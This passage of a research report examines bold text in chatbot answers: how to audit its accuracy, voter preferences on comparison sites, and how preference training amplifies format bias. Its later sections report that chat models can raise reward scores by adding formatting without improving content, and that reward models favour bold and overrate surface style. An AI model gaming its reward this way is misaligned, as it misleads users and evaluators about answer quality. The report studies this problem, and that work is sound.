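(Zhao and colleagues found that an error made the next fact only slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1 and nothing detectable further along. But they measured each error against the average for its own answer, so this figure leaves out the tendency of some answers to be worse throughout.)

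The correction can be smaller for the gap in accuracy between bold and plain claims than for an average, because a hard subject lowers the accuracy of both kinds of claim in an answer, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of this effect. The easiest way to make the correction is to resample whole answers. From 200 answers, a program draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of resampling.

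The number of answers matters as well as the number of claims, so twenty answers would not be enough, however many claims they contained. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for a related method, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Detecting a small gap in accuracy also takes many claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 87% and 90%, an auditor would need about 1,800 bold claims and 1,800 unbolded ones, even if all of them were independent. The problem is worse with newer models because they make fewer mistakes. If 98% of a model's claims are right, a sample of 2,000 contains only 40 errors, and the auditor will need harder questions.

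### A worked example

Suppose an auditor collects 2,000 claims, 600 bold and 1,400 plain, and sorts them into general claims and claims about names or numbers. These figures are invented.

| Type of claim | Bold and correct | Plain and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | 384 of 480 (80%) | 288 of 360 (80%) |
| General claims | 114 of 120 (95%) | 988 of 1,040 (95%) |
| All claims | 498 of 600 (83.0%) | 1,276 of 1,400 (91.1%) |

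The accuracy gap between bold and plain claims is −8.1 points, with a 95% interval of about −11.5 to −4.8 by the textbook formula, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Yet within each type of claim, bold makes no difference. The gap arises because the model tends to bold names and numbers, which make up 80% of the bold claims but only 26% of the plain ones. Multiplying that 54-point difference by the 15-point difference in accuracy between the types gives the 8.1 points.

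For a reader who skims an answer and goes by the bold, the raw gap is what matters. The bold claims are wrong 17% of the time, whatever the reason. They make up 30% of the claims but contain 45% of the errors (102 of 226). Someone with time to check only a few claims should start with the bold ones, which is the opposite of trusting them. (A reader who already knows that this chatbot is worse at names and numbers learns nothing more from the bold.)

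The within-type gap is more useful to a developer deciding what to change. In this example, making the model better at names and numbers would correct some claims, but removing the bold would correct none. A developer who saw only the raw gap might wrongly conclude that the model tends to bold its guesses, and try to train it to stop.

The raw gap can be negative even when bold is a sign of accuracy within a type. If 85% of the bold names and numbers were correct instead of 80%, and nothing else changed, bold would be a sign of accuracy among names and numbers. But only 87.0% of all bold claims would be correct, which is still a lower share than for plain claims.

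Splitting the claims by type makes each comparison less precise. In the example, the textbook interval is about 5.5 points either side of zero for names and numbers, and about 4.1 for general claims. Even with 2,000 claims, the audit couldn't rule out a gap of a few points within either type. Auditors should use only a few types and choose them before looking at the results, because with twenty types, at least one would probably show a gap by chance.

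Position in the answer is probably worth including in the test. GPT-4o's opening sentences were so accurate that if a model bolds its first sentence, its bold text could be more accurate than the rest simply because the first sentence is the most likely to be correct.

### How an audit can go wrong

Some bold text, such as the label "**Key facts:**", makes no claim that could be true or false. A splitter may still turn it into a claim by mistake, and a checker may then mark it correct. If the audit in the example had also counted 600 such labels as correct bold claims, bold accuracy would have risen from 83.0% to 91.5% and the negative gap would have disappeared. Many full sentences also contain nothing to check. Metropolitansky and Larson and their fellow annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences in a set of answers from Microsoft's Copilot.

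An answer may also repeat one mistake, such as a wrong founding date that appears in bold at the top, in a table and in the conclusion. *CREDENCE* (2026) scores each pair of claims for similarity and treats a score of 0.92 or more as repetition. An auditor who does this needs a rule for claims that appear both in bold and in plain type, such as counting them once, as bold. A similarity check could still treat a wrong birth date and the wrong age that follows from it as separate mistakes.

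Mistakes can also carry over between turns of a conversation. In *HalluHard* (2026), GPT-5 repeated 16 of its 299 wrong first-turn references in later turns, and GPT-5-thinking repeated 21 of 223. An audit of long conversations should therefore resample whole conversations rather than single answers.

Harder questions may draw more formatting. A question about tax law might get headings and a dozen bold terms, while "What is the capital of Peru?" gets one plain sentence. Bold claims would then look less accurate only because they appear more often in answers to hard questions. To avoid this, the auditor can compare bold and plain claims within each answer and average the differences. This excludes answers whose claims are all bold or all plain, so the auditor should report how many were excluded.

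The same model may also format its answers differently in different settings, partly because of the system prompt, the instructions that an app gives a model before the user's question. Freeburg's tests used no system prompt and asked for 1,000-word essays. GPT-4.1 produced 6.3 markdown features (headings, bullet points, numbered lists and bold passages) per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 about 1, and GPT-5.4 none. Anyone auditing GPT-5.4 under these conditions would have found no claims in bold to check, even if people using it in an app saw plenty.

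One person in the OpenAI forum thread reported too much bold in the ChatGPT app but not on the website. Another user, in *How to deal with this annoying ever-present bold text in ChatGPT?*, wrote that instructions against bold worked for only five or six exchanges. These are anecdotes, but an auditor can easily guard against both problems by collecting answers from the product that people use, including some from late in long conversations, and recording the date, the model version and any instructions.

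### Does a heavily formatted answer contain fewer errors?

A reader might treat heavy formatting as a sign that the whole answer is reliable, rather than trusting only the bold parts. An auditor can test whether this is justified by measuring how heavily each answer is formatted and checking whether the share of wrong claims falls as formatting increases. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses measures that would suit this test, including the number of headings and the absolute and relative amounts of bold text.

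Length is the main complication. Longer answers tend to contain more markdown, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found in answers from a French site where people compare chatbots. They also tend to be less accurate per claim. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 500 words instead of 100, the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. For other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Heavily formatted answers could therefore look less accurate just because they are long. Comparing different models would also be misleading, since a more accurate model might happen to use more or less markdown.

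A better test is to ask the same model the same question, say, ten times, and check whether the answers with more formatting contain fewer errors than answers of similar length with less. This keeps the difficulty of the question constant.

Comparing the accuracy of bold and plain text would not show whether formatting affects accuracy or merely accompanies it. An auditor could test this by adding an instruction to avoid markdown to half of the requests. Freeburg found that such an instruction removes nearly all markdown, but it might also change the content of the answers. And the test would show only what happens when a developer removes formatting, not whether the formatting readers normally see is a sign of accuracy.

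*ListQA* (2026) gives one reason to doubt that neat structure and correct facts go together. It tests whether models can answer factual questions with correctly structured lists, for example using sub-bullets only when the question calls for them. When closed-source models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, their answers became more factually accurate, but they chose the wrong structure more often. Several open-weight models got better at structure when they reasoned first.

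### Comparing bold with the model's own confidence

Models might bold the claims they are more confident in, even if those claims are no more likely to be correct. Testing this requires a measure of the model's confidence in each claim. One option is the probability the model assigned to the claim's words as it wrote them. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a claim.

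This measure gives longer claims lower scores because it multiplies more probabilities, so the auditor should compare bold and plain claims of similar length. The asterisks that mark bold text are also tokens, and may affect the probability of the words that follow. An auditor could remove them and have the model score the same words again. Fadeeva and colleagues do this with retrieved documents, rescoring a model's answer after removing the documents it was based on.

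Asking the model to state its confidence is simpler, but its stated confidence may vary too little to compare with its use of bold. Pawitan and Holmes (2025) report in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo stated 100% confidence on all 250 questions about logical fallacies, although they got roughly a third of the answers wrong.

In other settings, a model's stated confidence gives some indication of whether its answer is correct. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, which overestimated their accuracy by 20% to 60% but were more often right when they stated higher confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) covered 12 models and found that self-rated confidence still predicted correct answers after adjusting for question difficulty.

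With a confidence figure for every claim, the auditor can check whether bold claims have higher confidence than plain ones, and whether bold helps predict if a claim is true once the confidence is known. The second check could use the regression log-odds(true) = *a* + *k* × confidence + *c* × bold, where bold is 1 for a bold claim and 0 for a plain one. If *c* is positive, bold claims are right more often than plain claims with the same confidence. If *c* is about zero, the bold would not help a reader who could already see the model's confidence judge whether a claim is true.

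If bold claims have higher confidence but no better accuracy, the problem is the model's overconfidence, which the bold text reflects. If they have neither, bold marks something else, perhaps importance. The auditor can also calculate how well bold alone separates true claims from false ones. In the invented example, bold has an AUC of 0.41, so a reader who treated it as a sign of truth would do worse than guessing. The model's confidence should separate the claims better than that, even if the model is overconfident.

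### Does sounding sure go with being right?

Without a direct measurement of bold text, the nearest evidence comes from studies of wording. In an early study, *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate how confident other models' answers sounded, checked the ratings by hand, and compared them with accuracy on ordinary factual questions. For 5 of 11 models, answers that sounded confident (level 4) were right less often than answers that sounded doubtful (level 2).

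The models in that study, such as Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now very old. Liu and colleagues also found that models rarely hedged unless told to, so there may have been few doubtful-sounding answers to compare. Another of their findings may hold up better: the number a model gave when asked for its confidence matched its accuracy considerably better than how sure its answer sounded.

Later work found a weak link between wording and accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared the accuracy of strongly worded answers to exam-style questions with that of moderately or weakly worded ones. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, though 15% of those answers were wrong. Two Llama models showed no significant difference.

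A model's wording is also only loosely related to its own confidence. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models could sound assertive when their internal certainty was low. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that different expressions of uncertainty generally did not correspond to clearly different levels of confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions often stated higher confidence but with worse calibration.

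Words such as "certainly" and "possibly" express how sure a writer is, yet models use them only loosely to do so. Bold has no such meaning, so it probably doesn't reflect confidence any better. It could still correlate with accuracy for another reason, for instance if models bold the facts they state first.

*HoT* used a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, to rate the highlighted passages in right and wrong answers on whether each was important to the question and matched the fact it referred to. In wrong answers, 13.8% of the highlighted passages got a low rating, more than twice the share in right answers. The highlights in wrong answers were therefore somewhat worse, but a reader couldn't tell this from the colour alone. The ratings also covered only relevance and matching, not whether each highlighted statement was true.

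In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, the most relevant recent work on surface cues, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that seven models wrote before answering multiple-choice questions. They used regression to find which words and phrases went with high confidence in the chosen option. Oddly, phrases containing "perhaps" were among those that went with higher confidence, while "let check" went with lower confidence. The words most strongly linked to confidence had little or no weight in a similar analysis of accuracy.

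Ozaki and colleagues then told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. For the small model Phi-4 mini, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.285 to 0.128, with accuracy almost unchanged. Telling the same model to use the phrases reduced the mismatch nearly as much, to 0.132, but its accuracy fell from 66% to 25%. The researchers present the first result as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence, but it is hard to see why opposite instructions would both reduce the mismatch if the phrases were responsible. Part of the change may come from giving the model an unusual instruction.

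Their analysis can't show whether bold text is associated with confidence, because they kept only words made of letters, which removed the asterisks that mark bold. Other researchers could run the same regression on models' finished answers with the asterisks left in, and add a second regression for accuracy.

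## Do people prefer formatted answers, and by how much?

People tend to vote for formatted answers over plain ones, but much of this preference is hard to separate from a preference for longer answers. The evidence comes mainly from websites where visitors compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote each. After adjusting for length, researchers estimate that bold text raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even vote by anywhere from almost nothing to a few percentage points.

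### From votes to rankings

The best-known of these sites is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, β. It uses the formula already given for reward models, with the strengths of two chatbots in place of the scores of two answers:

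P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Suppose A beats B in 73% of votes, and B beats C in 73%. Each gap in strength is about 1, so A leads C by about 2 and should beat it about 88% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. Sites usually rescale the strengths so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

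### How style control works

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. One possibility was that voters were rewarding style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes two hypothetical models, one that gives correct but terse answers and one that is weaker on substance but writes long, well-formatted answers in markdown. The ordinary formula gives each model a single strength score, which mixes substance with style.

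Style control adds four measurements to the formula: the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists.

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one of these features. Each γ is a coefficient, estimated from the votes, that measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. If γ for bold is zero, knowing which answer had more bold text doesn't help predict the vote once the formula accounts for its other terms.

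To calculate z for length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. This gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then standardises the result, so one unit of z is one standard deviation of this relative difference across all the votes. It treats the other three features the same way.

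The method can separate a model's formatting from its other qualities only because the formatting varies from answer to answer. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* found that Claude wrote many of its answers with no bold or headings. If Claude never used bold and a rival always used the same amount, the votes couldn't show whether people liked the bold or the rival. Because the amounts vary, the regression can in effect test whether a model wins more often than its strength predicts when its answer has more bold than usual relative to the opponent's.

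The style-controlled ranking is based on the model strengths from this regression. It estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

### What Chatbot Arena's votes showed

GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th in the 2024 analysis, and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. (LMSYS also named Llama-3.1-405B as a model that rose substantially, but its table of overall ranks has that model in 6th place before and after. On hard prompts it went from 4th to 3rd.)

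LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and that the effects of markdown were "second order". In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer votes in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding emoji and the emotional tone of each answer, and found a similar pattern. The last column below shows what each of their coefficients implies when two models are equally strong and one answer is one unit higher on that feature but equal on the others.

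| Feature | 2024, without length | 2024, with length | April 2025, with length | Chance of winning, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 | 50.3% |

An answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of otherwise even contests, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.2381) is 0.559. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 50.3%. On the 400-point scale, these advantages are worth about 41 points and 2 points, respectively.

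LMSYS did not publish the standard deviations needed to convert units of bold into numbers of bold phrases. But the relative difference can never be larger than 1. If its standard deviation were, say, 0.5, the most lopsided pair possible would be about two units apart, and the bolder answer would win only 50.7% of the time.

These figures are tiny, but voters may still care about markdown. The three markdown coefficients added up to 0.211 when LMSYS left length out of the regression, and including length cut that total by about two-thirds, to 0.074. Long answers tend to have more markdown, and the regression tends to attribute most of the shared effect to whichever feature predicts votes best, in this case length. Some people who seem to vote for length may be voting for the structure that comes with it, or the reverse.

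Arena still uses the method, and now publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without style control. In July 2025 LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* described the style coefficients as fairly stable over time, but it showed them only in a chart, and no newer table of figures seems to be public. In August 2025 the site made the plain Bradley–Terry model the default for search again because, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena did not say what the differences were, though they would be useful to know because search answers are the closest thing on the site to Google's AI Overviews.

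### Do other sites agree?

The data company Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard inside its own chat application. From time to time the application offers someone in the middle of a conversation a second, anonymous answer to compare with the one from their current model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) found that people preferred longer answers, more heavily formatted answers and answers that took longer to load. An answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (These are raw win rates, so they include whatever else differed between long and short answers.)

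Scale AI also tested two models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, that did not consistently return markdown when other companies' software called them. It showed people the answers as they came, and both models ranked low. Adjusting for markdown alone raised o3 from 9th place to 5th and gave o4-mini more points, though it stayed 12th, as one would expect if plain text had lost them votes. But when Scale AI also adjusted for length and loading time, o3 went back to 9th, because each of those adjustments on its own lowered its rank. Scale AI counted all markdown elements together, so we can't tell from its results how much of the preference was for bold.

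The most detailed estimates for bold come from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* analysed about 137,000 of its votes, across 116 models, and found that bold predicted votes better than headings, lists, emoji or code blocks did. Answers with one standard deviation more bold had 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting, and 11.0% higher odds on the same votes when it also included length, vocabulary and sentence structure. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, the one with more bold would win 54.6% of the time by the first estimate and 52.6% by the second.

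The French estimate for bold is slightly larger than the French estimate for length, which was 8.3% higher odds, or 52.0%. It is also much larger than Arena's 50.3%, but *What Wins a Vote?* warns that the two studies' coefficients are not comparable, because it standardised the plain difference between the answers and LMSYS standardised the relative difference. On the relative scale, 30 bold phrases against 10 is the same as 3 against 1, but on the plain scale the gap is ten times as large. If voters respond to an answer that is visibly full of bold, the plain scale should pick this up better.

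The estimates for length also differ partly because the French regression includes the share of an answer's words that are not repeats. That share automatically falls as an answer gets longer, so it absorbs some of the effect of length. Before the researchers added this and the other language measures, length had the largest coefficient in the French data too. The sites also differ in language, users and models, so nobody can say how much of the gap between the estimates for bold is real.

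A reanalysis of Arena's votes suggests that the choice of scale matters. In a blog post, Andy Liu (2026) used plain differences in 11 features to predict the winner in a public set of 140,000 votes. Word count was the best predictor and bold was second. Unlike Arena's regression, Liu's did not adjust for which models were competing, which can inflate the result. In the French data, the estimate for bold was 29.1% without that adjustment and 11.0% with it.

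### What votes cannot show

All these results are observational. Apart from a small comparison that researchers ran alongside tests of LLM judges, the public evidence on human preferences comes from answers that differed in content as well as formatting. For example, an answer with six headings may also cover six points while the other answer covers two.

Scale AI's result on loading time shows how misleading such coefficients can be. Slower answers won more often, though people probably don't enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggested that people may unconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledged that something it hadn't measured could explain the pattern. For example, slower models may give better answers. Models that use more formatting may also give better answers, so the coefficients for formatting could be misleading in the same way.

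Adjusting for the identity of the model removes only part of this problem. It accounts for the possibility that good models use more bold in general, but the same model might also use more bold when its answers have more content. For example, a model might produce a structured list of causes on a subject it handles well and two vague paragraphs on one it handles poorly.

Liu tried to avoid this problem by looking at contests between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Liu reasoned that if style were only a stand-in for quality, it would stop predicting the winner in these contests. The AUC for style fell from about 0.73 in lopsided contests to 0.585 in close ones, while the two models' overall win rates gave only 0.53. Liu's conclusion that "formatting decides the winner" when models are evenly matched is too strong, because an AUC of 0.585 is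 not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Two models with equal records can also give answers of very different quality to the same question, so the better formatted answer may also have been the better one.

Votes also don't measure belief, since people can prefer an answer without trusting it. Many visitors ask questions they can't answer themselves, so if they vote for a false answer, the formatting may have made it convincing or only pleasant to read.

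### Is a liking for formatting a bias?

Style control is often described as removing a bias. Compar:IA, which has it on by default, presents it as removing the influence of length and formatting. On the site's live ranking in July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Whether this made the ranking fairer depends on why people had voted for the formatted answers.

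Voters may have had a good reason to prefer formatted answers, since formatting can make an answer easier to use. A numbered list helps someone following a recipe find their place again, and a table helps someone compare three phones. A 2018 meta-analysis of research on teaching materials by Schneider and colleagues, cited in *What Wins a Vote?*, covered 103 studies with 12,201 participants. It found that signals such as headings and typographical emphasis helped people on average to remember material and apply it to new problems, and reduced the mental effort they reported. If formatting does the same for chatbot answers, people who vote for the formatted answer are choosing a better one, and style control removes part of what makes it better.

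The French votes offer some support for this view, because the preference varied with the task. Code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming requests, where they make code easier to copy, and with 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks, where they have little use. More bold went with winning on requests for explanations, summaries and advice but not on translations. Voters who just liked the look of markdown would presumably have liked it everywhere. (The researchers sorted the requests with simple keyword rules that nobody had validated, so these differences are only suggestive.)

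Other results fit the bias explanation better. When people voted after a single question, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 15.8% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for length and language. When they had asked at least one follow-up, the odds were only 3.1% higher. Bold should help readers navigate a second answer about as much as a first. But if voters treat it as a sign of quality when they know little about the two models, its influence should shrink as they learn more, as it did here. Preferences for length and varied vocabulary shrank much less. However, visitors chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or habits.

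If votes for formatting were pure bias, removing the influence of formatting should make the ranking agree better with tests of ability. *What Wins a Vote?* checked this against seven benchmarks, and the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the differences was large enough to rule out chance, so the comparison doesn't settle whether these votes are pure bias.

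Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because models that used more formatting also tended to rank higher before any adjustment (a correlation of 0.60). If capable models happen to format more, a ranking that rewards formatting will agree with ability tests whether or not voters had a good reason to prefer formatting. These benchmarks also measure things like science knowledge and programming, not whether a person could find the answer on the page.

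The two explanations can also both be true. A person could sensibly prefer a bulleted list of side effects because it is easy to check against a leaflet, and the formatting could still lead them to trust its claims more than they should.

Voting sites could learn more by running an experiment, as *What Wins a Vote?* recommends. They could show the same answer with or without formatting, chosen at random, and compare the votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to randomised trials of length and markdown, but no results seem to have appeared. The experiment would be more informative if people also had to use the answer, for example to find a dose or follow a set of steps. Their preference would look reasonable if they voted for the formatted version mainly on tasks where it made them faster or more accurate, and much more like a bias if they voted for it just as often where it didn't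 help.

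## How does preference training turn a liking for formatting into a habit?

Votes suggest that people only mildly prefer bold text once researchers adjust for answer length, yet many chatbots use it freely. This is partly because preference training can exaggerate a mild preference. A reward model may reward formatting more consistently than did the people whose choices it was trained on. A chat model trained to score well on that reward model may then format far more answers than it did before.

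Raters notice layout more easily than accuracy because they can see it at a glance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings therefore gets only a weak signal about whether an answer is true.

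A reward model can learn a preference for lists from the human choices it is trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. They may have chosen it for other reasons, but a reward model can't easily separate those reasons from the formatting.

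### The same answer with and without bold

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of formatting by collecting chatbot answers that contained a given feature, such as bold or a list, and making a copy of each with only that feature removed. They showed 200 pairs per feature to GPT-4 Turbo and six open models that score or compare answers. A model that ignored formatting would choose the formatted version about half the time.

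GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain version in 1%, and rated the rest as ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives bold a win rate of 89.5%. Four of the six open models had win rates above 95% for bold, including the reward models ArmoRM (98%) and FsfairX (95.5%). Zephyr's was only 37.5%. Models that prefer bold don't always prefer other formatting. ArmoRM chose lists only 50.5% of the time.

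These win rates measure how consistently a model prefers bold, not how strongly. A reward model that scored matched answers equally except for a tiny bonus for bold would choose the bold version every time, but the bonus would almost never change its choice when one answer was clearly better.

Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting outweighed something else. In one, GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a trigonometry problem and preferred the one the researchers considered slightly more rigorous. When they added bold to the other solution, GPT-4 preferred that one. Two examples are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

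### How few examples it takes

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model learns such a preference by training several on nearly the same data. They took comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and removed every comparison containing the feature they were testing. They then added a small number of matched pairs in which the formatted version was always labeled as the better answer.

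| Matched pairs added, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Adding a few hundred pairs raised the win rate for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The starting figure, from 200 pairs, is only just distinguishable from an even split. In each added pair, the two answers differed only in formatting, and the formatted one won. It would probably take many more examples of ordinary data to produce the same preference, because the answers differ in many ways and people's choices conflict.

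*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses the same kind of added pairs and reports win rates of 89.0% for bold and 92.5% for lists with standard training. Both figures also appear in Zhang and colleagues' paper, so it would be unwise to count them as an independent replication.

A reward model may learn to prefer bold quickly because the language model it is built on can already detect it. *SteerRM* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature responded to the double asterisks around bold text in passages as different as an introduction to two employees and an advertisement for a house. Formatting features like this one appeared in early layers and transferred well between reward models. Training may therefore only need to link an existing feature to a higher score.

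### From the reward model to the chat model

Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to train chat models with two common methods. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic cycle, the reward model scores new answers throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of better and worse answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The pairs can all come from the original chat model, or the developer can collect new answers after each round of training.

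The main comparison used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that rarely wrote in bold, and a reward model trained with both kinds of added pairs. All the trained models below started from that version of Llama 3.

| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Score on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.37% | 27.0% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
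| DPO, three rounds with new answers | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% |

The share of answers with bold rose about seventyfold over three rounds of DPO, while the maths score rose by less than four points. After the first round, which used 20,000 questions, the model had about as much format bias as the model trained for a single round on all 60,000. The later rounds mattered because by then the chat model was producing more formatted answers for the reward model to choose from. Adding formatting is also easier than improving content, so a chat model can raise its reward score by formatting more even when it can't make its answers much better.

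Because the reward model was deliberately biased, these runs show what can happen but don't estimate what happens in ordinary training. Two models from other developers suggest that the bias can also arise without being added deliberately. Both started from the same version of Llama 3 and were trained against reward models without the added pairs. After training, one used bold in 41.5% of its answers and the other in 7.85%. In a separate experiment, DPO increased the use of bold and lists in a version of Llama 3 that already used a lot of formatting, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither.

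Formatting can also increase without further training of the chat model. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes several answers and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. With the deliberately biased reward model, the share of answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew.

The experiments show that preference training can produce heavy formatting, but they can't show how much of any particular chatbot's formatting came from it. Zhang and colleagues did not have the resources to test larger models, and the companies behind the main chatbots publish little about their reward models. The habit is not inevitable, since GPT-5.4 used no markdown in Freeburg's essay test.

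### A small model of amplification

A hypothetical example shows how a preference can grow over several rounds. Suppose half of a chat model's answers contain bold, and bold is unrelated to quality. Answer quality follows a bell curve. The reward model measures quality perfectly but adds a bonus for bold equal to one standard deviation of quality. In each round, the chat model writes pairs of answers, the developer keeps the higher-scoring answer from each pair, and the chat model learns to use bold as often as the kept answers do.

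When one answer has bold and the other doesn't, the bold one wins about 76% of the time. (The difference in quality between two random answers has a standard deviation of √2, so a bonus of 1 is worth about 0.71 of these larger units.) If *p* is the share of answers with bold, the share in the next round is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.76

The first term covers pairs in which both answers have bold, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share of answers with bold rises from 50% to 63%, then 75%, then 85%. Even if the reward model picks the answer without bold in a quarter of mixed pairs because that answer is better, the chat model still ends up using bold in most of its answers.

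The example assumes that new answers vary in quality as much as before, that the chat model copies the kept answers' use of bold exactly, and that the bonus stays the same however common bold becomes. With a bonus a tenth as large, the share would take ten rounds to rise from 50% to about 64%. Starting from 0.37%, as in the Llama experiment, the share would take about eleven rounds to pass 27% even with the full bonus. In the experiment itself, DPO passed 27% in three rounds, because it also pushes the chat model away from the losing answers and can move it further in each round.

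Developers usually limit this drift with a penalty for departing from the original chat model. The standard goal is to maximise the average reward minus this penalty, which is η times the distance from the original. If formatting is unrelated to the rest of the score, the ideal solution multiplies the original model's odds of using bold by e^(*b*/η), where *b* is the bonus for bold. In the usual formula for reward models, e^*b* is the odds that a person would choose a bold answer over an otherwise equal one, so the multiplier is those odds raised to the power of 1/η.

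Zhang and colleagues used η = 0.1 for DPO, which in the ideal solution raises the odds ratio for a preference to the tenth power. If a reward model learned a preference as mild as the one in the French votes, where more bold went with 11% higher odds of winning, the odds of bold would be multiplied by 1.11¹⁰, or about 2.8. A chat model that used bold in 10% of its answers would then use it in about 24%. A two-to-one preference would multiply the odds by 1,024 and put bold in 99% of answers. Actual training usually stops well short of the ideal solution, so these figures are upper limits more than forecasts. Still, training with even a perfectly accurate reward model can turn a mild preference into a strong habit, because it rewards the chat model for favouring whatever people prefer on average, even slightly.

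Formatting habits might also spread between models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Since chat models differ in how they use markdown, a reward model that favours one model's style could pass on that model's formatting too. But this remains a guess, because the researchers measured how probable each text was under the models, not how it was formatted.

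### Newer judges

Research on format bias in LLM judges is fairly recent. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) listed twelve biases, but not formatting. By 2026, format bias had become a standard concern. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for instance, counts the double asterisks in each answer as part of a method for correcting reward models.

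*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on answers to 50 questions, each in a markdown version and a plain prose version with the same content. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie. The style bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no overall preference and +1 means markdown always won. For 30 of the pairs, people also chose which version they would rather read and use.

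| Judge | Style bias, all pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
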